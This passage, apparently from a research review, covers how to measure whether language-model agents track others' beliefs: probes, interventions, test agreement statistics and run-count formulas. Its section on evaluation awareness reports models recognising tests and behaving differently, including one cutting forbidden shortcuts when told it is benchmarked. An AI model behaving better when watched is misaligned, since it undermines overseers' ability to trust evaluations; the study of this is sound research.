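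The slot is not specific to beliefs. A slot found using sentences about Anna's belief kept 87% to 95% of its effect on sentences about the real colour, and vice versa. Yet in one of the Qwen models, a probe on the colour words classified them perfectly by whether they came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. The interventions show that the model chooses between the two later, although the probe alone might have suggested that it separates them at the colour word.

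Steele and colleagues also have the best control for unintended routes by which the copying could affect the answer. They took the router's activations from a separate text about someone's belief about another object, in a third colour. If the copying had carried a colour across, the model would have named the third one, but it always named the colour that Anna believed the cup to be. They then removed the router from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. OLMo 2's accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size, or the router for reality, made almost no difference. The model must therefore normally rely on this part. *Mechanist* (2026) describes similar evidence from Pythia, another open model, whose ability to answer questions about beliefs developed during training in step with the effect of disabling certain attention heads.

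Steele and colleagues tested whether it matters how a belief arose by comparing beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model must infer from what someone saw. In the models without instruction training, a slot found with one kind of belief kept 74% to 97% of its control over the other. But the slot also holds the real colour, so the two kinds of belief share a place to store a colour, whether real or believed. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that models also use the slot and router for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. A model may keep Anna's belief separate from the facts in much the same way as it does the plot of a novel. People might do the same, so this doesn't count against the model, but a working router is not by itself a theory of mind. The prompts never required the model to predict what Anna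 would do.

### Telling a belief from what usually goes with it

Even a variable that passes all these tests might track something that usually accompanies a belief, such as where a person was, rather than the belief itself. To check, researchers could compare four versions of the Thursday when the caretaker changed the community hall's delivery instructions.

| What happened | Was Priya at the hall? | Did she open the file? | Which entrance does she expect? |
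|---|---|---|---|
| She was travelling, and nobody told her | No | No | North door |
| She was travelling, and the caretaker phoned her | No | No | Side gate |
| She was in the next room and heard nothing | Yes | No | North door |
| She opened the file but read the wrong booking | No | Yes | North door |

A variable for her belief should differ only in the second row. One that recorded her presence would differ only in the third, and one that recorded whether she had opened the file would differ only in the fourth. Zhu and colleagues varied whether a character saw the change, and Steele and colleagues added beliefs that the text states outright. Neither study included a character who saw the evidence but misread it.

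The choice of models is harder to fix. Only the companies that run closed models such as GPT-5 can record their activations, so outside researchers use open models, often with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Very small models are unsuitable, because Steele and colleagues found that reliable tracking of what a character saw emerged only somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Repeating an experiment across model families and sizes helps, and Prakash and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters.

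### Reading a model while it acts

An internal measure can be uncued if researchers take it while the model is doing something else. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came close to this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their repeated games, they gave the model the payoffs and the earlier rounds and asked only for its next move. They recorded the activations just before the model chose, and trained probes on them to predict hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. They did the same in a poker game and in The Chameleon, a party game. For four of the five hidden facts, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to a direct question. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on many games with known answers.

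A probe might also compute the opponent's strategy from a record of past moves rather than read it from the model. The researchers tested this by training the same kind of classifier directly on the information in the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the original probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of moves. It performed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the model must have done some of the computation for those two.

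The models made poor use of the information about their opponents that probes could decode from their activations. The best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the repeated games. Pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy brought the model's choices closer to the expected ones in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In one set of games, the larger models chose the best reply most often in the condition where the probes were worst at reading the opponent's type, so they were apparently able to play well without that information.

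These variables mostly describe what the model has inferred about an opponent's habits or cards, not what the opponent believes. The exception is The Chameleon, a game in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide that fact. A probe that identifies this player therefore detects who lacks a piece of knowledge. But the rules state that somebody lacks it, and the researchers did not test whether changing this variable altered the model's play.

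Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents that do not use language. They trained small networks to make soup with a partner in the video game Overcooked, and rewarded them only for progress with the soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, and the agent decided which job its partner did. Probes could read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, with increasing accuracy as the game went on. The probes were much less accurate when the agent could not choose its partner's job. The agent was never told to study its partner, so the result is clearly uncued. However, it concerns the partner's ability rather than its beliefs or intentions, and ability is visible in how often the partner acts. The researchers also read the memory without changing it, so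 they did not show that the agent used this information to assign jobs.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing intervention. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict the joint behaviour of two simple automata that react to each other. Each automaton has a hidden state, and the network kept a separate estimate of each. Replacing one estimate with one from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied, although this did not work for every pair of automata.

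If the automata have R and S hidden states and the second has X possible actions, a combined estimate needs up to RSX − 1 numbers, while separate estimates need R + SX − 2. With three states each and two actions, a combined estimate needs up to 17 numbers and separate ones need 7. A network can therefore come to represent others separately just because doing so takes less space. However, the beliefs in the paper's title are the network's own estimates, and the automata's hidden states are not beliefs about anything.

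Two other studies work with language models in more familiar settings. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses a model's impression of its user into a single vector. The researchers train the compression, leaving the model unchanged, until a copy of the model given the vector instead of the conversation answers questions about the user much as the original would. They can then read the vector or edit it to change the model's replies. The vector records attributes of the user but not the user's mistaken beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes at every step of a task with a key and a door, but only to read the agent's own beliefs about its location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

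None of these studies reads another person's false belief from an agent working on an unrelated task, though the methods for doing so exist. Researchers could train a probe on stories about who has heard what, then apply it unchanged while an agent writes Priya's invoice email, both in runs where she has heard about the side gate and in runs where she hasn't. They would need to take the reading before the reasoning trace mentions what she knows, or the probe might only pick up the agent's own words. If the reading differed between the two sets of runs, they could then alter that variable inside the model, which should make the warning about the gate appear or disappear without changing the amount on the invoice. If the probe found nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent might represent Priya's belief in a different form when nobody has asked about it.

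## Whether different measures agree

A multiple-choice question, a coded email and a probe inside the model could each test whether an agent tracks what another person knows. If all three measure that capacity, their results should agree. Psychologists look for such agreement when they cannot observe a capacity directly, and they also check that the agreement does not have an unrelated cause.

### Traits and methods

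Two questionnaires may rank people in the same order just because careful readers score higher on both. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Tests have convergent validity if they agree when they measure the same trait by different methods. They have discriminant validity if they agree much less when they measure different traits, even by the same method.

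Suppose researchers test many AI agents on two abilities, tracking what people know and tracking where things are. They measure each ability with questions about a story and by scoring what the agent does while it runs the community hall. In the hall, the knowledge test is whether the agent warns Priya about the side gate only if she has not heard about it. The location test is whether it sends a volunteer to the cupboard where the chairs are now. The correlations below are invented. The figures on the diagonal show each test's reliability, which is how well it correlates with a repeat of itself.

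| | Knowledge, questions | Knowledge, actions | Places, questions | Places, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, questions | 0.90 | | | |
| Knowledge, actions | 0.55 | 0.80 | | |
| Places, questions | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.90 | |
| Places, actions | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The question and action tests of knowledge correlate at 0.55, and those of place at 0.60. Both correlations are higher than those between the two sets of questions (0.35) and between the two sets of actions (0.30), so scores depend more on the ability tested than on the method. If the 0.55 and the 0.35 were swapped, an agent's answers about what people know would predict its answers about cupboards better than they predicted whether it warns Priya, and the questions would mainly measure skill at answering questions.

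Most of the AI studies described so far provide only part of such a table. *EnactToM*, for example, has a belief score and an action score for each task, but it does not measure a different ability for comparison.

### Agreement among tests for people

If an AI system's results on different tests of theory of mind hardly agree, that doesn't by itself show that the system lacks the capacity, because people's results on such tests hardly agree either.

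Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of theory of mind tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores on the tests hardly correlated at any age. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, report that the correlations among the adults ranged from −0.115 to 0.125. They thought tests chosen on theoretical grounds might correlate more strongly.

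Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 students five measures. The students answered questions about deeply nested beliefs, explained why characters in short stories said things they did not literally mean, and described films of moving triangles that seem to coax or mock each other. They also chose words to describe the expression in photographs of eyes, and rated their own ability to see things from other people's points of view. The highest correlation was 0.27, between the nested beliefs and the short stories, and no other correlation exceeded 0.19.

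The researchers also measured vocabulary, which allows a rough check of discriminant validity. Vocabulary correlated at 0.25 with the test of nested beliefs, almost as strongly as the short stories did. It also correlated at 0.25 with the eyes test, which correlated at no more than 0.11 with any other measure of theory of mind. The eyes test therefore has more in common with the vocabulary test than with the other measures of theory of mind, even though the students had definitions of all the answer words. Vocabulary does not explain the link between nested beliefs and short stories, because that correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.26 when the researchers controlled for vocabulary and several other variables.

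Unreliable tests also lower these figures, because a test that barely agrees with itself cannot agree strongly with anything else. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

The reliabilities were 0.69 for nested beliefs and 0.48 for the short stories. Correcting for unreliability raises their correlation from 0.27 to 0.27 / √(0.69 × 0.48), or about 0.47. The eyes test had a reliability of only 0.31, and the same correction raises its correlation with nested beliefs from 0.11 to 0.24, which is still low.

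*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024), a review of 75 measures used with adults, found somewhat better agreement. Of the 93 reported correlations it found between measures, 63 exceeded 0.19. That is a low threshold, and when a study reported several correlations for the same two tasks, the review used the largest. In about half of the measures with usable data, the average score was above 85% of the maximum on at least one scale, which leaves little room for people to differ. A few pairs of tests agree much better. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.49 between the eyes test and a task based on a short story.

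Nearly all adults can work out what someone else believes, and a correlation reflects differences between individuals, so these figures aren't evidence that adults lack a theory of mind. The differences may come from vocabulary, attention or interest. *Mindreading quality versus quantity* points out that existing measures often confuse how motivated people are to think about minds with how good their conclusions are. Cued and uncued tests of AI could differ in the same way. A question about Priya's belief prompts the agent to consider it, but performance on an unrelated task depends much more on whether the agent is inclined to do so, and the two tests could therefore disagree even if both are sound.

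Because the two tests agree only weakly, a good score on one is no substitute for giving the other, whether to a person or an AI agent.

### Points, forecasts and fitted strategies

Sohail and colleagues compared several measures of the same behaviour. They collected 2,099 runs of language models and data from 251 people in the two games described earlier, one in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and the other a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors. They recorded points and, from some of the language models, forecasts of the opponent's moves. They also fitted mathematical models of strategy to each player's sequence of choices to infer how deeply the player was reasoning.

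In the working game, a player using the simplest of these strategies only learns which choice has been rewarded. A first-order player bases its choices on an estimate of how often the employer inspects. A second-order player also considers how its own choices will change what the employer expects. The researchers asked which strategy best predicted each group's choices.

| Player | Average points | Forecasts of the employer | Best-fitting strategy |
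|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to forecast | 27.8 | Better than chance | Second order |
| People | About 27 | – | Second order |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | Second order |
| DeepSeek, told to forecast | 25.1 | No better than chance | First order |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to forecast | 22.4 | Worse than chance | Second order |

All three measures agree for GPT-4.1, but they conflict for Gemini. Gemini's fitted strategy suggests that it worked out what the employer expected, yet it predicted the employer's moves less accurately than a coin toss would. The fitted strategy probably describes a pattern in Gemini's choices and not the reasoning behind them. A simpler habit of reacting to recent rounds might fit the same equations.

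Sohail and colleagues checked for this by letting each fitted strategy play the game and comparing its behaviour with the real player's. The strategy fitted to people closely reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The one fitted to GPT-5 switched in 43% of rounds, whereas GPT-5 itself switched in 53%. The mismatch was much worse for DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt. Of the strategies the researchers tried, the simple one that learns from payoffs fit DeepSeek best, but it worked in 66% of rounds when it played by itself, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1.4%.

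The two games also give different impressions of DeepSeek. In Rock, Paper, Scissors with the ordinary prompt, its best-fitting strategy was to estimate how deeply the opponent is reasoning and go one level deeper. The same strategy fitted people best. A researcher might describe DeepSeek as an adaptable reasoner from this game alone, but in the working game it looks like an agent that always shirks. Telling DeepSeek to forecast its opponent raised its score in the working game but not its overall score in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

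GPT-5's results are more consistent. It did at least as well as people in both games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, its fitted depth was most often correct against all three opponents, while people's was clearly correct only against the simplest one.

Within each group, though, players who more often reasoned at the right depth hardly scored better. The correlation was 0.16 for people, 0.18 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for GPT-5, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This result means little for the models. The 182 GPT-5 players in this analysis were all the same model with the same instructions, so the differences between them were mostly chance. The low correlation for people is more informative, because people differ from each other.

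### The same item as questions and as actions

Researchers can compare items within one model instead of comparing players. Slater and colleagues did this with NCP-ExploreToM, in which a model moves people and objects until a character holds a given belief. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the same goals were already met, and asked a question about every part of the result. The model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly.

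The table shows the results for the 440 false-belief tasks.

| Model | Passed both | Questions only | Actions only | Neither | Normalised failure lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 | 0.356 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 | 0.320 |

Normalised failure lift measures how far failing the questions predicts failing the action task:

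lift = [P(fail action given fail questions) − P(fail action)] / P(pass action).

Lift is 0 when failing the questions does not help predict whether the model fails the action task, and 1 when the model fails the action task every time it fails the questions.

GPT-5 failed 90 of the 440 action tasks, a rate of 0.2045. It failed the questions for 102 tasks, and it also failed the action task in 28 of those, a rate of 0.2745. Its action failure rate was 0.0700 higher on tasks whose questions it failed than across all tasks. Dividing this difference by its overall pass rate on the action tasks, 0.7955, gives 0.088.

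Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 231 of 440 action tasks (52.5%), including 172 for which it passed the questions. It failed the questions for 85 tasks, and of those it failed the action task for 59 (69.4%) and passed it for 26. Its action failure rate was therefore 16.9 percentage points higher on tasks whose questions it failed than on all tasks. This is 0.356 of the largest possible rise, which is 47.5 points, its overall pass rate on the action tasks.

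The lift is also the proportion by which the pass rate falls on tasks where the model failed the questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rate falls from 47.5% to 30.6%, so failing the questions is a useful warning. For GPT-5, it falls only from 79.5% to 72.5%. GPT-5's results on the question and action versions differed on 136 of the 440 tasks, when about 150 would be expected if its successes on the two were unrelated. Its average scores don't show this because they are similar, at 76.8% for the question versions and 79.5% for the action versions.

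Slater and colleagues say that the predictive link does not hold for GPT-5, and suggest that models trained to work as agents may handle a task better when it is presented as an agent task. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 could choose the simplest way to create the belief in the action version, while in the question version it had to follow whatever story the researchers' program had produced. GPT-5's high pass rate does not explain the low lift, because adding harder tasks with four or five goals lowered the lift further, to 0.054.

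GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ less than their lifts suggest. The correlation between passing the questions and passing the action task is 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.1, which passed only 36% of the action tasks, also has a fairly low lift, so the weak link between the two measures is not limited to the strongest model.

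Even the higher lifts may not come from beliefs. Each task had one, two or three goals, and each additional goal made it harder. Failures on the two versions would therefore tend to coincide on the three-goal tasks even if the versions had nothing else in common. Researchers could remove this effect by calculating the lift separately for each number of goals.

Chance can make agreement between measures look weaker than it is. The published counts contain one result per version of each task, so they don't show how often GPT-5's answers would change if it were asked the same questions again. Until someone measures that, the weak agreement could mean either that the two versions test different abilities or that a single attempt is an unreliable measure of either ability.

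### Self-knowledge in Ackerman's game

Ackerman compared the four components of the Ask, Tell or Pass game across models. When models had to act without a reasoning trace, scores on the three components about other players correlated fairly well with one another. Self-knowledge, which tests whether a model recognises that its own information may be out of date, correlated with none of them. This difference was much smaller when models had a reasoning trace.

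This pattern suggests that knowing about others and knowing about oneself are separate abilities in these models, but the evidence is limited because no model did much better than chance on self-knowledge without a reasoning trace. In one of Ackerman's controls, five of the seven capable models scored exactly 50%, the score a model gets by always passing the turn. If the best models all have the same self-knowledge score, that score can't correlate with their scores on anything else.

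Ackerman's averages are more helpful because they cover two traits and two methods. On the same scenarios, models either chose an action or answered a direct question about who knew what. The table shows the percentage correct for six capable models and for the seven weakest models still available, all without a reasoning trace. The capable models' action averages are calculated from their individual scores.

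| | Capable models, actions | Capable models, questions | Weak models, actions | Weak models, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.8 | 61.5 | 39.3 | 73.8 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.7 | 95.0 | 44.0 | 86.4 |

Among the capable models, changing the method shifts results by 5 to 8 percentage points, while changing whose knowledge is at issue shifts them by more than 30. These models show the same weakness under both methods, which is convergent evidence that they have trouble recognising their own ignorance. Among the weak models, the method affects results far more than whose knowledge is at issue. Whether two measures agree can therefore depend on which models the researcher tests.

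### Correlations across models

Psychologists can recruit hundreds of unrelated people, but AI researchers have few models, many of them closely related. Ackerman had 22 models without a reasoning trace. If two tests correlated at 0.40 across 22 independent subjects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.70. Ackerman's models are not independent, since three of the seven capable ones in the control are versions of Claude. Sohail and colleagues report a correlation of 0.735 between how often a group switched and how much it earned, with a confidence interval from 0.063 to 0.948. This correlation is based on eight groups, including three models that each appear twice with different prompts.

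General ability is a more serious problem because it can make unrelated tests agree. A newer, larger model usually does better at false beliefs, arithmetic and programming alike, so tests of all three will correlate across models. Ackerman found that self-knowledge was the only component unrelated to general ability and release date. General ability may therefore explain much of the agreement among the other three. Researchers can estimate how much agreement is left by measuring general ability (g) separately and calculating a partial correlation between tests x and y:

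r(xy without g) = (r(xy) − r(xg) × r(yg)) / √((1 − r(xg)²) × (1 − r(yg)²)).

Suppose two tests of theory of mind correlate with each other at 0.72, and each correlates with general ability at 0.80. Controlling for general ability, the correlation between the tests falls to (0.72 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.22. General ability would then explain most of the apparent agreement between the tests. However, controlling for it can remove too much, since reasoning about minds may be part of what makes a model generally able.

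Very high and very low scores can also mislead. If a model passes 98% of the items on each of two tests, the tests must agree on at least 96% of matched items, even if they measure unrelated abilities. High scores can also make a correlation uninformative. The six models listed earlier for SimpleToM scored between 95.6% and 98.5% on mental states, so any correlation with their behaviour scores would depend on a spread of about three points. Claude 3 Haiku passed only one of the 440 false-belief action tasks in NCP-ExploreToM. The model had failed the questions for that task, so its lift of −0.111 depends on a single pass.

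These problems are worst for tests that observe ordinary work without cues, because there are few established measures to compare them with. French, Kennedy and Krendl (2025) describe the same difficulty with naturalistic tests for people. They also describe an alternative, which is to check whether a new test separates groups already known to differ, such as younger and older adults. Yeung and colleagues call this known-group validity.

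AI researchers could create such groups themselves. Steele and colleagues removed the "router" from a copy of OLMo 2, and that copy could not report what Anna believed. Researchers could give a simple version of the invoice task to that copy, to the original, and to a copy missing a random part of the same size. Suppose the original warns Priya mainly when she has not heard about the gate. If the task depends on tracking her belief, the copy without the router should warn her about equally often whether or not she has heard, while the copy missing a random part should still warn her mainly when she has not. Researchers would also need a task of similar difficulty that involves nobody's beliefs, to check that removing the router had not made the model worse at everything.

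## What uncued tests cost and when a cued test is better

To compare the copies of OLMo 2 on the invoice task, researchers would need hundreds of agent runs and someone to classify the emails. Asking each copy what Anna believes takes one short prompt, and a computer can mark the reply. Uncued tests can show what an agent does when nobody points it to a mental state, but they take more work and their results are harder to interpret, so for some purposes a cued test is better.

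### What a cued test does well

Whoever writes a story decides what every character saw, so each question can have a known right answer. The writer can also change one fact and keep every other word the same. Once the items are written, asking thousands of questions takes little effort, and researchers can repeat each one many times to see how much the answers vary. Agent studies often skip this repetition, as Yin and colleagues did in their household and calendar tests.

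A direct question also gives an upper estimate of what an agent can infer. If an agent is asked which entrance Priya expects and can't answer, it is unlikely to work this out while preparing her invoice. The estimate is not a strict maximum, however. In the study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 completed some action tasks despite failing the matching questions.

Some real requests contain the cue. If the caretaker would ask the agent whether Priya has heard about the gate, asking that question is a realistic test. Gurney and colleagues expect a socially capable AI to answer such requests and also to reason about minds without being asked.

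### What silence can mean

When coders find no warning about the gate in Priya's invoice email, the agent may never have considered what she knows, or may have chosen not to mention the gate. It may also have planned a warning and forgotten it, or written one so vague that the coders missed it.

A simple calculation shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose that whenever the agent considers what Priya knows, it infers her belief correctly 90% of the time. After a correct inference it plans a suitable warning 70% of the time, and it communicates a planned warning clearly 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is

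0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504, or about 50%.

The agent's best skill is inferring beliefs, but someone who saw only its 50% success rate might conclude that it does this poorly. Perfect inference would raise that rate only to 56%, while perfect planning would raise it to 72%. A second agent with rates of 60%, 95% and 90% would score 51%, although it is much worse at inferring beliefs.

A correct choice can also mislead about how well a model represents people's beliefs. At 218 points in their household tasks, Yin and colleagues asked models where to send someone for an object, given where that person believed it was. Qwen3.5-4B chose correctly at 145 of these points, but each time its separate account of people's beliefs contained at least one error. The choice depended on a single belief, so the model could get it right while being wrong about others. At 26 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose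 wrongly even though its account was entirely correct.

### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Agents may seldom volunteer a warning during unrelated work, and rare behaviours need many runs. If an agent does something with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a test needs about 3/p runs, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a single run. That is about 300 runs for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs, and about 3,000 for one that occurs once in 1,000.

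Researchers also have to compare the uninformed and informed conditions. If the true warning rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Warns when Priya has not heard | Warns when she has | Runs per condition |
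|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 15 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |

In the last two rows, as in the second, the agent is twice as likely to warn Priya when she needs the warning as when she doesn't, but the test needs far more runs to show this. Small samples are risky here, as psychologists learned from the infant experiments that later failed to replicate.

Repeating a situation also adds less information than running a new one, because an agent tends to treat the same situation in the same way. If researchers run each situation m times and the results within a situation correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 situations, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 208 independent ones. However, someone has to write each new situation and establish what each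 person in it knows.

Researchers can make the behaviour more common by making the evidence easier to notice, for example by putting the new delivery instructions next to the price of the hall. The test then needs fewer runs, but it becomes more like a cued test.

### Starting simple or starting realistic

Slater and colleagues describe two ways to design such tests. A "bottom-up" design starts with a simple, well-controlled task and adds demands one at a time. Their own test is bottom-up, and its goals don't include a reason for wanting someone to hold a belief. Later versions could add such reasons, or characters who refuse to move. If success drops after one addition, researchers know where to look for the cause, but they may learn little about real work from the early versions.

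A "top-down" design starts with realistic work, which makes it harder to attribute a result to one ability. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers take real conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details and replay them with a new model before its release. The requests are natural because they come from real users. But nobody controlled what those users knew, so a researcher studying theory of mind would have to find conversations in which the users later revealed it. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside researchers generally cannot see such data, because the conversations are private.

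For now, the bottom-up approach of starting with simple tests suits theory of mind better, because so many failures in realistic tasks have causes other than poor theory of mind. A developer with access to real conversations can still use them to check whether the simple tests miss something important.

### When the agent recognises the test

Even if the materials contain no cue, an agent may detect that it is being tested and try to infer what the researchers want to see. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use.

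In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had nine leading models judge whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 models themselves and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

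These figures themselves come from a cued test. Asking a model whether a transcript is a test raises the suspicion that it might be. In one part of the *EvalDetectBench* study, six models misidentified real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that a model's answer to this question does not show whether it had recognised the test while working on the original task.

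Looking inside the model avoids having to ask it a question, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it examined. But the probes may be detecting layout, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that they responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked models directly in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.68 on ordinary transcripts but 0.51, close to chance, on a set where tests and real requests each appeared in both formats.

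A natural-looking email task should therefore be harder to recognize as a test than a multiple-choice story. It may not be, though, since the models in Needham and colleagues' study were best at recognizing tests in transcripts of agents at work.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a newer model. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and, because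 runs were expensive, tested only one change of wording on Fable 5.2.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective of the test raised their success rates substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered them. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the objective by mentioning a measurement of agent behaviour.

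In the invoice task, an agent that merely suspects a test has learned little about Priya. If it guesses that the researchers want to know whether it considers her knowledge, that guess acts as a cue. If it wrongly guesses that they are checking whether it sticks to its instructions, it may leave out a warning that it would give in real work. The informed condition can detect an agent that responds to suspicion by mentioning everything, but not one that starts to reason about Priya's knowledge, because that agent will behave correctly in both conditions.

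Researchers can check whether the agent has guessed what the test measures by adding a line that states it to half of the runs. If the agent's warnings match Priya's knowledge much better in those runs, it had probably not guessed the objective in the others. If nothing changes, the agent may have guessed the objective without the line, or the line may not affect its behavior.

Reading the reasoning trace is not enough to tell whether a model is aware of being tested, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always mention this awareness. For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read the model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these tools linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not report how those choices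 changed, so readers cannot tell whether the test results look too good or too bad.

Cued tests of theory of mind are less affected when an agent recognises that it is being tested. A question about Priya's belief already reveals what the researchers want to know, so recognising the test gives the agent little extra information.

### The methods compared

In the table, a false positive is a result that makes an agent seem to track someone's mental state when it does not. A false negative is a result that hides an ability the agent has.

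| Method | What it can show | Main false positive | Main false negative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | What the agent can infer when asked | A memorised plot or a shortcut in the wording | A question that seems odd or ambiguous | Very low |
| Altered settings | Whether an ability carries over | Training on similar alterations | Ignorance of the new subject | Low |
| Actions with a stated belief goal | Whether the agent can bring about a belief | One recipe that fits most tasks | Poor planning | Moderate |
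| Repeated games | Whether the agent adapts to a partner | Repeating whichever move wins | Poor strategy | Moderate |
| Shared tasks | Whether agents tell teammates what they lack | Telling everyone everything | Trouble finding objects or a route | High |
| Coded behaviour in ordinary work | Whether the agent acts on others' knowledge unprompted | A narrow behaviour rule, or a correct guess about the test | A decision to stay silent | High |
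| Probes and interventions | Whether an internal variable tracks a belief and affects behaviour | A variable for something that usually accompanies the belief | A representation that the probe misses | High, and requires access to the model's internals |

The methods in the table go wrong in different ways, so using several together can compensate for the errors of each. For example, memorising a story does not help an agent write a well-timed email, and an agent that plans poorly can still answer a question.

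### A battery built from the same items

To find out why an agent fails an uncued test, researchers can run the same situation in four versions. For the community hall, these would be:

- **Uncued:** the agent prepares and sends Priya's invoice.
- **Reminder:** the request also tells the agent to consider whether Priya knows about the delivery arrangements.
- **Belief supplied:** the request states which entrance Priya expects.
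- **Direct question:** the agent sees the same booking file and log, but only has to say which entrance Priya expects.

Every version needs an informed and an uninformed condition. Each run should start in a new conversation so that one version cannot cue another. In the table below, an agent passes a version if it responds correctly in both conditions. Supplying the belief serves the same purpose as in the shared tasks.

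| Uncued | Reminder | Belief supplied | Direct question | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The agent takes account of Priya's knowledge unprompted, or follows a rule that fits these cases |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | It can do this, but did not think of it or did not consider it worth raising |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | It can infer her belief when that is its only job, but not while doing other work |
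| Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | It cannot reliably work out what she believes |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | It can infer her belief, but does not turn it into a suitable message |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | It follows a behaviour rule, or the question is badly worded |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | The item is faulty, or the agent lacks several of the necessary skills |

The second row leaves some doubt, because a reminder also suggests that a warning would be welcome. An agent that had noticed Priya's mistake but thought it shouldn't interfere would produce the same pattern. Researchers could add a version in which the agent's standing instructions tell it to pass on anything useful, without mentioning Priya or deliveries. If the agent then warns her, it had probably held back earlier out of caution.

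Real results will be percentages, and researchers can use them to estimate where an agent loses most of its successes. Suppose the agent from the earlier calculation considers Priya's knowledge unprompted in only 40% of runs. When she has not heard about the gate, its expected rates are:

| Version | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uncued | 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 | 20% |
| Reminder | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 | 50% |
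| Belief supplied | 0.70 × 0.80 | 56% |
| Direct question | 0.90 | 90% |

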